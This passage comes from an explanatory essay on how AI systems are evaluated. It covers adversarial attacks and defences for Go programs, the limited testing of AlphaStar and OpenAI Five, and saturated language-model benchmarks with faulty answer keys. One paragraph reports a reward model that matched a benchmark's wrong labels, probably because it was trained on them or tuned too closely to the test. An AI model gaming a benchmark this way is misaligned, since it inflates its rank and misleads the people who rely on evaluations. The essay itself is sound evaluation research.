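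The table shows how much the results depend on search. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that did much of this work.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
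| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

No defence achieved human robustness. Amateurs can easily learn to protect a ring, and a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. The defences did better on the other two definitions. The separate adversary almost stopped winning once KataGo used 4,096 visits, and training it further did not help. The ninth-round adversary did much better against a deep search, but its training took 26 percent as much computing as KataGo's. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks used 18 times as much computing as learning to stop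 them, so the defences made attacks harder to find but did not rule them out.

### Why self-play may be to blame

The transformer result shows that convolution is not necessary for the weakness. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a reader who had blamed convolution accepted this, but noted that the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. The two kinds of network may therefore fail for different reasons.

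Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself always faces an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions, which may reduce exploration. This could preserve an error about rings. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy playing the other side does too, so it is unlikely to attack the ring. When the ring survives, the result seems to confirm the mistaken rating.

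Some idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that nobody can beat, and the limit poker team came very close to one. Go programs are not guaranteed to reach such a strategy, because their networks generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

But the suspicion remains unconfirmed. All the programs in these experiments used both self-play and deep neural networks, so the results cannot separate their effects. A fair test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it in the same way. Tseng and colleagues recommend work in this direction.

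### How much the weakness matters

Go programs still beat professionals who play normally, even though the undefended KataGo usually loses to a strong amateur who knows the cyclic attack. Some people went too far and concluded that the programs had never been superhuman. The title of a 2023 forum post, cited by Tseng and colleagues, says there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong human players beat the strongest ones.

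The adversary's poor play makes the result more worrying, though some may dismiss the adversary because of it. A loss to a better Go player would only have shown that KataGo could improve. But this adversary loses to amateurs, so it can beat KataGo only because KataGo makes mistakes that amateurs would avoid.

More search helped the original, undefended KataGo. The adversary's win rate against it fell from 97 percent at 4,096 visits to 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 60 to 84 percent. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, which makes search alone an impractical defence. Search combined with adversarial training was far more effective, at least against the separate adversary in the second experiment.

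The adversary could also play as many games as it needed against KataGo, which never adapted. A company can prevent this by keeping its program private. But Pelrine and other players won without such access, after learning the strategy from an adversary. Keeping a program private therefore makes a weakness harder to discover, but gives little protection once somebody has found it in a similar program.

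Outsiders cannot test AlphaGo itself. DeepMind researchers attacked a copy of AlphaZero and won 65 percent of Go games when the copy used 800 visits, according to Wang and colleagues, who estimate that it played at least as well as a top-200 professional. AlphaGo had a similar design, so it probably had similar weaknesses. Only DeepMind could have found out whether Lee or Ke could have beaten AlphaGo with a cyclic attack.

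### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since then, and whether its current networks still have the weakness is an open question.

A match in July 2026 did not settle the question. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap in each of three games against KataGo. He lost the first and won the next two. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking, and puts the value of the handicap at about 17 points. Shin planned to avoid fights and protect this lead, and he won his two games by 4½ and 11½ points.

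Pelrine beat KataGo years before Shin did, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat it. Pelrine gave the program nine stones, while Shin received two. Shin is a much stronger player, but he was trying to outplay KataGo, while Pelrine was using a known weakness in an older version. Shin's three handicap games give a rough measure of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human under those time limits, but very little information about its worst case.

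### What players have learned from the programs

Professionals now train with Go programs. According to Scientific American, Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied the effect using 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by comparing its estimated chance of winning with that of the move KataGo would have chosen. They concluded that experts make better decisions than before the programs arrived, and that the programs helped by encouraging new moves.

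TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who regularly trains with AI, disagrees. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) argues that the same data suggest the programs have had minimal impact on human performance. One difficulty is that KataGo scores the moves, so a player who memorises the opening moves it rates highly gets a higher score for them, with or without understanding them. Better scores late in the game, where memory is little help, would be more convincing evidence of skill.

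In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) used KataGo to estimate how strongly the groups and disputed areas on a board depend on one another. They called this dependence tension. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was higher after AlphaGo's win than before, and came close to the level in games between copies of Leela Zero.

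The timing supports a smaller role for AI than the paper's title suggests. Tension began to rise after 2008, when programs were improving but still far from beating top professionals, although it peaked between 2016 and 2019. Higher tension also doesn't necessarily mean better play. Random moves produce the most tension for much of the game, and beginners' games have more of it than masters' games. Cerioli and colleagues found that professionals make more errors as the fights accumulate, while programs do not. They interpret this to mean that people have learned to enter more complex positions but still find them hard to handle.

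Lee Sedol has no doubt that players have improved. At an event in September 2026, he said the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo was like that between heaven and earth, as Jang (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*. Lee said Go had shown that people's ability rises quickly as they understand AI and learn from it. He knows the game extremely well, but a difference between two players of different generations may have other causes.

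Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before their adversarial programs did. Those players mostly studied the moves KataGo recommends, which show little about the positions it misjudges. Pelrine learned the cyclic attack from records of games KataGo lost.

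## Abandoned by the sponsor: StarCraft II and Dota 2

A domain is abandoned when its sponsor stops the work before answering the question it set out to answer. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI went on to test whether its system could beat the best players at the full game, on equal terms, over many games.

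### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each plays one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), and professionals tend to specialise in one.

AlphaStar played its first professionals in private in December 2018. It beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0, and a week later beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind published the results the following January in *AlphaStar* (2019). These ten games used one map and one race, Protoss, which TLO does not normally play. According to Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, the two men faced 11 different versions of AlphaStar in 11 games, so neither could learn an opponent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next.

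MaNa won the eleventh game, a live exhibition in January. In the first ten, AlphaStar received a list of every visible unit on the map, while a person sees one screenful at a time. For the exhibition, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera. MaNa found and exploited a situation in which this version handled its units badly. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training time mattered more than any flaw the earlier versions shared.

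Players also complained about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had pointed out that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and had credited its wins to better decisions. Five days later, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa looked at what the players used their actions for. MaNa was fastest near the start of his second game against AlphaStar, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving orders. AlphaStar was fastest in the battle that probably decided the game. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found no clear case of a player exceeding about 450 actions per minute in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds on six occasions, without a misplaced click. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar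 probably won through speed, but that this is harder to prove than many critics thought.

### League training

The version DeepMind published in October 2019 came from a method called league training, which deals with a weakness of self-play. A program that plays only its latest self may go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and forget how to beat the strategies it has dropped. StarCraft strategies form similar cycles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure:

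1. A neural network learns to predict people's actions in 971,000 recorded games. This alone produced a program better than 84 percent of ranked players.
2. Twelve copies of the network then learn from wins and losses. Three of them, one for each race, are main agents, which try to beat everyone.
3. Three are main exploiters, which train against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
4. Six are league exploiters, which look for strategies that beat the whole population.
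5. At intervals, each adds a frozen copy of itself to the league as a lasting opponent. A main exploiter then returns to the imitation network and starts again, and a league exploiter sometimes does.
6. The main agents play about a third of their games against one another's current versions and most of the rest against frozen players, favouring those they find hardest to beat.

In a simple version of the last rule, the chance of facing an opponent is proportional to how often the agent fails to beat it. If an agent beats three old opponents in 100, 90 and 50 percent of their games, their weights are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so it stops playing the first and plays the third five times as often as the second.

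After 44 days the league held almost 900 players. In a smaller experiment with one map and one race, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a lead equivalent to scoring about 84 percent in direct play. The main agents also got better at beating programs trained to follow 17 strategies that the team had held back for testing. These results are good evidence that the league made AlphaStar more robust, but all the attackers were DeepMind's own. The defended versions of KataGo also beat the attackers they had trained against, then lost to new ones.

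### The new limits

DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), describes stricter limits. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The game's counter could record each one as up to three actions, so a burst could still register as about 790 actions a minute. The agent also had to view the map through a camera. TLO, who had joined the project as an adviser, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

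In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) argued that the contest was still unequal, after building a small-scale copy of the system and studying 90 of its games. Liu calls the camera fake because AlphaStar could still see and select its own units outside the camera view. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the program could select units more flexibly than people can, but say that it did not seem to exploit this.

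Liu also recalculated the action rates. In the Protoss games, AlphaStar averaged 200 actions per minute and its opponents 247. Excluding clicks that had no effect, AlphaStar averaged 182 and its opponents 154. The opponents spent about half of their actions moving the camera, while AlphaStar spent about a third. Liu therefore estimates that AlphaStar issued 58 percent more useful commands per minute. This is strong evidence that AlphaStar had a mechanical advantage, but it doesn't show that AlphaStar would have lost without one.

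Liu's larger complaint is that DeepMind changed the problem. The research tools it released in 2017 with Blizzard, the game's publisher, required programs to select units on the screen, much as a person does with a mouse. AlphaStar instead picked them from a list. Liu feared that people would think the original problem was solved and stop working on it. Checkers researchers had faced the same belief for decades after Samuel's program beat Nealey.

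### What a ladder rank shows

DeepMind rated AlphaStar on the ladder, the official online system that matches players of similar strength. The final agent for each race played 30 games under anonymous accounts. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three reached the level of Grandmaster, the highest league, and placed above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe.

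The remaining 0.2 percent is about 180 people. When the team checked its rating method on TLO's latest 200 games, it got a rating of 6,334, higher than that of any of the three agents. The Protoss agent would win about 46 percent of its games against a player with that rating, and the Zerg agent about 19 percent, according to the formula in the paper. Thirty games also determine a rating only to within about 250 points either way, even against well-matched opponents.

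More games would have narrowed the margin, but a ladder rating would still have differed from the result of a long match. Ladder opponents keep changing, and most did not know they were playing a program. In a long match, one strong player can try an idea, see how the program responds and use it again. Vinyals and colleagues say that their conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They stopped an earlier round of testing because players had identified the program after 50 games. This was sensible for estimating a rating, but it ended the test just when opponents could have started to adapt.

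AlphaStar's record against top professionals is thin. *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) notes that AlphaStar had won some games against professionals and lost others, and had not come close to a 50–0 run. It describes a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but made up for them with very good mechanics. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

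*Take That, Humans!* reports that players lined up to play AlphaStar at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019, and generally lost. According to spectators, it beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1. Like AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, the match was too short to prove much by itself. Another player reportedly won seven of ten games at the same event and had largely figured out how the program played by the end. Ten games are weak evidence, but they come closer to the missing test than anything on the ladder.

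### OpenAI Five and the seventeen heroes

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Before the game, players choose characters, called heroes, from a pool of more than a hundred. Each hero has its own abilities, so much of the strategy depends on how a team's heroes work together and which heroes the other team has picked.

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and both teams had to choose from those. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) also lists four items that OpenAI left out because they let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts determined which items to buy and controlled the courier that delivers them.

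Two teams of five can choose from 17 heroes in 4,900,896 ways. With 117 heroes there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ ways, or 4.6 billion times as many. Many of these line-ups would play alike, so the full game is not billions of times harder. But OpenAI Five never encountered most of the full game's heroes or the strategies they make possible.

The system lost to two professional teams in August 2018 at The International, the game's biggest tournament. OpenAI then increased its training roughly eightfold. Between October 2018 and April 2019, it won all 12 of its listed games against four professional teams. The last two were against OG, the reigning world champions, on 13 April. A team evenly matched with its opponents would win two games out of two a quarter of the time, but 12 out of 12 only about once in 4,000 attempts. The 12 games are therefore much better evidence that the system was stronger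 than its opponents than the two games against OG alone, although OpenAI kept improving the system between games and some games used fixed or identical line-ups.

The small pool of heroes may have helped the system before play began. OpenAI had calculated the system's chance of winning with every possible line-up, which would be impractical with the full pool. OG had learned to choose from a pool with a hundred more heroes. After OG's first pick in the opening game, the system's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent.

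OpenAI Five also received everything its team could see at once, while people have to click around the map to find it. It could not see the rest of the map, although The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) reported that it could. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a simple visual test. Berner and colleagues do not think these differences significantly biased the comparison, but they report no match in which the system had to use a screen and mouse.

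### Four days against the public

OpenAI did try to find its system's worst case. It had reason to, because an earlier program for one-on-one games had been easy to confuse. Visitors to The International in 2017 played that program more than 1,000 times and found three kinds of trick that worked. One was to get the computer-controlled soldiers to chase the player instead of marching towards the base.

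From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could register to play OpenAI Five in an event called Arena. OpenAI Five won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 percent. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, most of which they were probably already losing. The system won 4,075 of the 4,117 games that people finished, or 99.0 percent.

Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five at least once. The network did not learn during the event, but players learned its weaknesses and shared them on Reddit and Discord. Vice's *We Will Win* quotes one professional who wrote, "They are not learning, but we humans are." Early in the event, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Vice that nobody had yet beaten the system twice in a row.

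Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team had won ten times by the end. ONE Esports describes these as ten straight wins and says the team avoided group fights, in which OpenAI Five excelled, and attacked along separate paths. Its players used invisibility to escape and cut off the enemy's soldiers before they could reach the base. They also bought items that damage buildings, because the system was slow to defend its most important building. A team has to win about 74 percent of its games to have even a 5 percent chance of ten straight wins. This run was the best result among thousands of teams, so luck may have contributed, but luck alone cannot explain it.

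In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman said nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on programs with hand-written rules. The ten wins don't contradict him, since the winning method took skill and coordination. But they do show that a repeatable way to win existed and that at least one team found it within four days. Given a month, others might have learned it, or OpenAI might have trained the system to resist it. Neither happened in public, because OpenAI had already announced that the system would stop competing.

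### What neither project tested

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | First AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game | Superhuman play at a difficult esport |
| Result | Grandmaster level with each race | 2–0 against the world champions, 99.4% of public games |
| Full rules | All three races, but four of the seven maps in use | 17 of 117 heroes, some items left out |
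| Equal interface | Not tested: a list of units and a partial camera | Not tested: data from the game in place of a screen |
| Repeated play | No planned test | Four days against the public, but no long match against one top team |

OpenAI's wins over professional teams support its claim on average, but only for Dota 2 restricted to 17 heroes. AlphaStar played something close to the full game of StarCraft II, but its ladder results were not superhuman. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes them more accurately in its subheading, which says that AlphaStar beat "all but the very best humans".

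### Whether outsiders can still find out

DeepMind released recordings of all of AlphaStar's ladder games, an outline of the training code and a detailed description of the network. The game environment and the human games AlphaStar learned from were already public. OpenAI published game recordings and a long technical paper. Neither company released its trained networks, so outside researchers cannot train an adversary against them the way researchers did against KataGo.

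The researchers who attacked KataGo suspected that self-play causes weaknesses like KataGo's, and they recommended training against more varied opponents. AlphaStar had trained that way three years earlier, so an attack on it could have shown whether the remedy works.

Both games also keep changing, which makes it harder over time to repeat a test even if every file survives. Dota 2's publisher released new versions while OpenAI Five was training, and OpenAI switched to one of them eight days before the match with OG. A checkers program from 1994 can still play checkers, but anyone who obtained OpenAI Five today would have to find the April 2019 version of Dota 2 and professionals who remembered how to play it, or else retrain the system and test something new.

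### The case for stopping

Both companies said they wanted better learning methods, and they used the games to develop them. In announcing its win over OG, OpenAI (2019) said it chose Dota 2 because the game seemed beyond existing methods. It expected to need new algorithms but found that it mainly needed more computing power. It also used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. Judged by the goal of better learning methods, OpenAI had learned what it set out to learn before it played OG.

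The work was also expensive. DeepMind trained each of its 12 agents on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, a total of about 17,000 chip-days. OpenAI Five used about 800 petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second). Neither figure includes the failed experiments or the staff.

The computing required is a weaker argument for leaving out the other hundred heroes. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues found that training with 80 heroes was only about 20 percent slower than with 17, at least in the early stages. Rerun, a second system they trained with about a fifth of the computing used for OpenAI Five, beat OpenAI Five in over 98 percent of games. If those results held up, extending Rerun to most of the heroes would have taken far less computing than the project had already used. But when OpenAI tried 25 heroes before the OG match, the new ones reached only about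 the 95th percentile of players after several weeks, and OpenAI did not know why. So either OpenAI had enough computing for the full game, or something about the game was harder than the small experiment suggested. If it was harder, continuing would have taught OpenAI something about its methods, which was the stated aim. The best argument for stopping is that adding heroes and multi-unit control might have taken engineers many months and taught them only a little.

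Irpan also regretted the small pool because Go players had learned new moves from programs, while Dota players could learn nothing from OpenAI Five about heroes it never played. OpenAI had written that the retirement "isn't the end of our Dota work", and its researchers trained Rerun that May and June. Their December paper still described a system with 17 heroes.

Work on StarCraft continued in other forms. In 2023, DeepMind researchers published *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a benchmark for comparing methods that learn the game only from recordings of human play. It was not another attempt to beat the human champions. Programmers had also held yearly contests in the original StarCraft since 2010, but these mostly rank programs against each other. Liu wrote in 2021 that no such program could beat professionals.

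Experts surveyed in 2016 were asked about a stricter goal for StarCraft II, a program that beats the best players at least half the time while seeing only the video on the screen. According to Korzekwa, the median expert gave this a 50 percent chance by 2021. AlphaStar never attempted it, and in September 2021 Liu still listed play through the human interface as an unsolved problem.

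## Saturated: when a benchmark can no longer rank the best models

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five stopped competing because their sponsors withdrew them. Language model benchmarks more often stop being useful because they become saturated, meaning that the best models all score near the maximum. Saturation alone doesn't show whether the models have mastered the task or the test has too few hard questions.

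### GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in 2018 and combined nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019. To measure how well people do, Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 examples of each task, and the crowdworkers averaged 87.1. In June 2019, little more than a year after GLUE appeared, a Microsoft system passed that average with a score of 87.6 (Synced, 2019).

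By then Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues had introduced a harder replacement in *SuperGLUE* (2019). About 20 months later, in January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human baseline, scoring 89.9 against 89.8. CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists a top score of 91.3 in 2022, when active competition ended.

That human baseline was a poor standard for judging a lead of a tenth of a point. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) explains that different teams measured human performance on different SuperGLUE tasks, using different methods. One team averaged individuals' scores, while another took a majority vote among several people, which tends to remove individual mistakes. For six of the tasks, crowdworkers practised on just 30 examples.

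MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. According to CodeSOTA, the best score rose from 43.9 percent at its launch in September 2020 to 86.4 percent in March 2023, but had reached only 92.4 percent by February 2026. Several prominent models released in 2024 and 2025 scored slightly below the 90 percent that Google's Gemini Ultra had reached in December 2023. Developers test their models in different ways, so differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that AI is outpacing the evaluations built to measure it.

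### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still score well below the ceiling. Five models that all score about 40 percent may share a weakness, and a better training method could separate them again.

To decide whether models are distinguishable, one has to know how much of a score is luck in the choice of questions. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the standard error of a score s on a test of n questions as

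standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n^α)

The exponent α is a number between 0 and 1. The usual formula in statistics has α = 1, but Akhtar and colleagues use 0.5. The benchmarks in their study range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate the results. They then divide the lead of the best model over the fifth-best by the standard error of that lead, which combines the errors of the two scores:

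R = (best score − fifth-best score)/√(SE₁² + SE₅²)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the five models' scores are equal and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a value below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and above 0.9 very high.

Suppose the best model scores 81 percent on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 76. With α = 0.5, the formula treats the 500 questions as √500, or about 22.4. The standard error of the lead is √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.76 × 0.24)/22.4), or about 12 percentage points. The 5-point lead gives R = 0.41 and an index of 0.85, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. Other values of α give very different ratings for the same scores.

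| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the formula counts | 1 | 22.4 | 500 |
| Standard error of the lead | 58 points | 12.3 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.93 |
| Index | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Label | Very high | High | Low |

### How far to trust the index

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on α and on the number of top models compared. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order), but only 18 percent kept their label. Changing α to 0 left 23 percent with the same label, and comparing the top three models instead of the top five left 48 percent. Most of the benchmarks whose labels changed moved to a neighbouring label. The index is therefore useful for comparing how crowded benchmarks are at the top, but not for deciding whether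 a particular benchmark is saturated.

The default α is also hard to justify as an estimate of error. It would make sense if the 500 questions were so repetitive that they held only as much information as 22 independent ones, but nobody has shown this for most benchmarks. Even the usual formula probably overstates the error, because it treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. Suppose the top-scoring model in the example gets 40 questions right that the fifth-place model gets wrong, and gets 15 wrong that the fifth-place model gets right. The lead is still 25 questions, or 5 points, but its standard error is only about 1.5 points and R is 3.4, which is clear evidence that the top-scoring model is better. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, which leaderboards often leave out.

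The labels also conflict with the paper's own statistical test, which treats two models as similar if R is at most 1.96, equivalent to an index of about 0.02 or higher. A benchmark with an index of 0.2 fails to separate its top models by this test but is labelled "low saturation". Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, is an example, with R = 1.23 and an index of 0.22. Akhtar and colleagues write that it still separates models well. Their default setting doesn't support this claim, but they are right, because the exam's top five models were 11.4 points apart and the usual formula gives an R of nearly 9.

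Finally, the formula doesn't measure how close the scores are to the benchmark's real ceiling. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, however low that score is. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly, has an index of 0.99, nearly the highest possible value, although its top models scored only about 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests stagnation.

### What the 60 benchmarks show

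Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly because developers often report results on them. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation. Setting α = 1 would lower every index and would probably reduce the number of benchmarks in those two categories.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43 percent of the benchmarks released in the past two years were highly saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. This difference is small and not statistically significant by itself. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, but models have also improved since the older tests came out, and the data can't separate these explanations. The number of citations made no significant difference once the researchers took age into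 account.

Some of the correlation with test size is built into the index's formula, although more questions do make it easier to tell models apart. If the benchmark in the example had 50,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.85 to 0.19.

Akhtar and colleagues found no measurable benefit from keeping test sets private, although many researchers expect private tests to last longer because models can't learn the answers in advance. Their conference slides list this idea among myths they had disproved, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large benefit. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent. Even a private test that prevents cheating can saturate, because models can get better at the task itself.

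Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age, and a few, including the puzzle collection ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after years of use. Expert authorship is the most promising of these design choices, but the comparison is tentative because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older.

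### What a full score can mean

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news if a benchmark's questions are sound and cover the task well. But models can also score about the same because the test is too short or too easy to reveal what they still get wrong.

A model that gets six in every thousand questions wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on a 500-question test. A perfect score therefore can't rule out an error rate of 0.6 percent, which would mean 6,000 mistakes in a million uses. Two models with perfect scores could differ tenfold in how often they fail, and the test would be too short to show it.

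This calculation also assumes that later questions resemble those on the test. Atlan, a software company, cites research in which reordering the answer options cut models' accuracy on MMLU by up to 13 percent. The order should make no difference to someone who knows the answer, though the research dates from 2024 and newer models may do better.

### Wrong answer keys

Errors in the answer key lower the score that a perfect model can get. If the key to a 1,000-question test is wrong for 60 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94 percent. When several excellent models all stop near 94, the last 6 points look like hard questions that no model can solve. A model can score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, which it might do by chance or because it saw the key during training.

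Two thirds of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied had documented problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), annotators checked a sample of MMLU questions by hand, tracing them to their original sources where they could. The paper reports a significant share of errors and little success in correcting them automatically. Atlan gives the share as about 6.5 percent. If the answer key is wrong for all of those questions, a model that knew every correct answer would score about 93.5 percent, barely more than the 92.4 percent the best model had reached by February 2026. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher, because some of the faulty questions are only unclear, and a model can guess what the writer meant.

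Benchmark makers often reuse older questions, errors included. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a way to find these errors by comparing the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test takers from weak ones. It can therefore flag questions that strong models miss more often than weak ones. When people checked the flagged questions, 81 percent were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3 percent of the rest.

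The audit also found that one reward model, a model that scores other models' answers during training, matched the wrong labels 78 percent of the time. Similar models matched them 38 percent of the time. The reward model had probably either been trained on the labels or been tuned too closely to the benchmark. On an ordinary leaderboard, those wrong answers would have raised its rank.

A faulty answer key can also make a nearly saturated benchmark look far from finished. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review problems from six benchmarks on which models seemed to do badly. Of the 308 apparent errors to which they assigned a cause, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from a grading program that rejected a correct answer, and only 19 from a mistake by the model. One grading program gave no credit for a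 rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two conventions to use, although their answers differ by a factor of four.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47 percent on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and 79 percent after physicists corrected them. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, and they removed 86 of the 202 questions as defective. Removing 86 failures raises a score of 47 percent to about 82 percent without changing any grades. It is right to remove the questions if they are defective, but the physicists didn't look for defective questions among those the model had passed, so the corrected score may be somewhat too high.

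On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, the model's score rose even more, from 32 to 87.5 percent. The physicists wrote their own answer key because they had no access to the official one. With this key, the model scored 83 percent on 56 of the 70 problems before anyone had repaired the wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 percent overall, twice its official result. Most of the difference must therefore come from how the two groups ran and graded the test. Possible reasons include faulty official grading and access to tools, but Ansari and colleagues couldn't see the official grades for individual problems.

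Once models are as good as the people who write the answer key, researchers need to check the key as carefully as the models' answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When the specialists rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and in every one of those cases Astra's answer was correct. Its final score with internet access was 49 out of 50. If five such errors had stayed in the key, for example, it would have scored 44, and readers would have concluded that it still struggled with about one problem in eight.

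The remaining problem, which no model solved, gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution depends on some play with the wording, so failing it is weak evidence of a gap in Astra's grasp of physics. The benchmark is nearly saturated for Astra but still separates weaker models. Two models whose weights anyone can download solved 27 and 21 problems. Each model took the test only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

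Checking only the answers on which a model and the key disagree is safer here than it would be for MMLU. The answers here are mostly long numbers that nobody could guess, so if a specialist and a model agree, both are probably right. On MMLU, they can easily make the same mistake because each question has only four options. In other fields, sponsors have dropped benchmarks altogether, including two coding benchmarks in 2026, because of faults in the questions or grading.

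### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Benchmark makers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google instead asked easy questions and required models to answer them correctly every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

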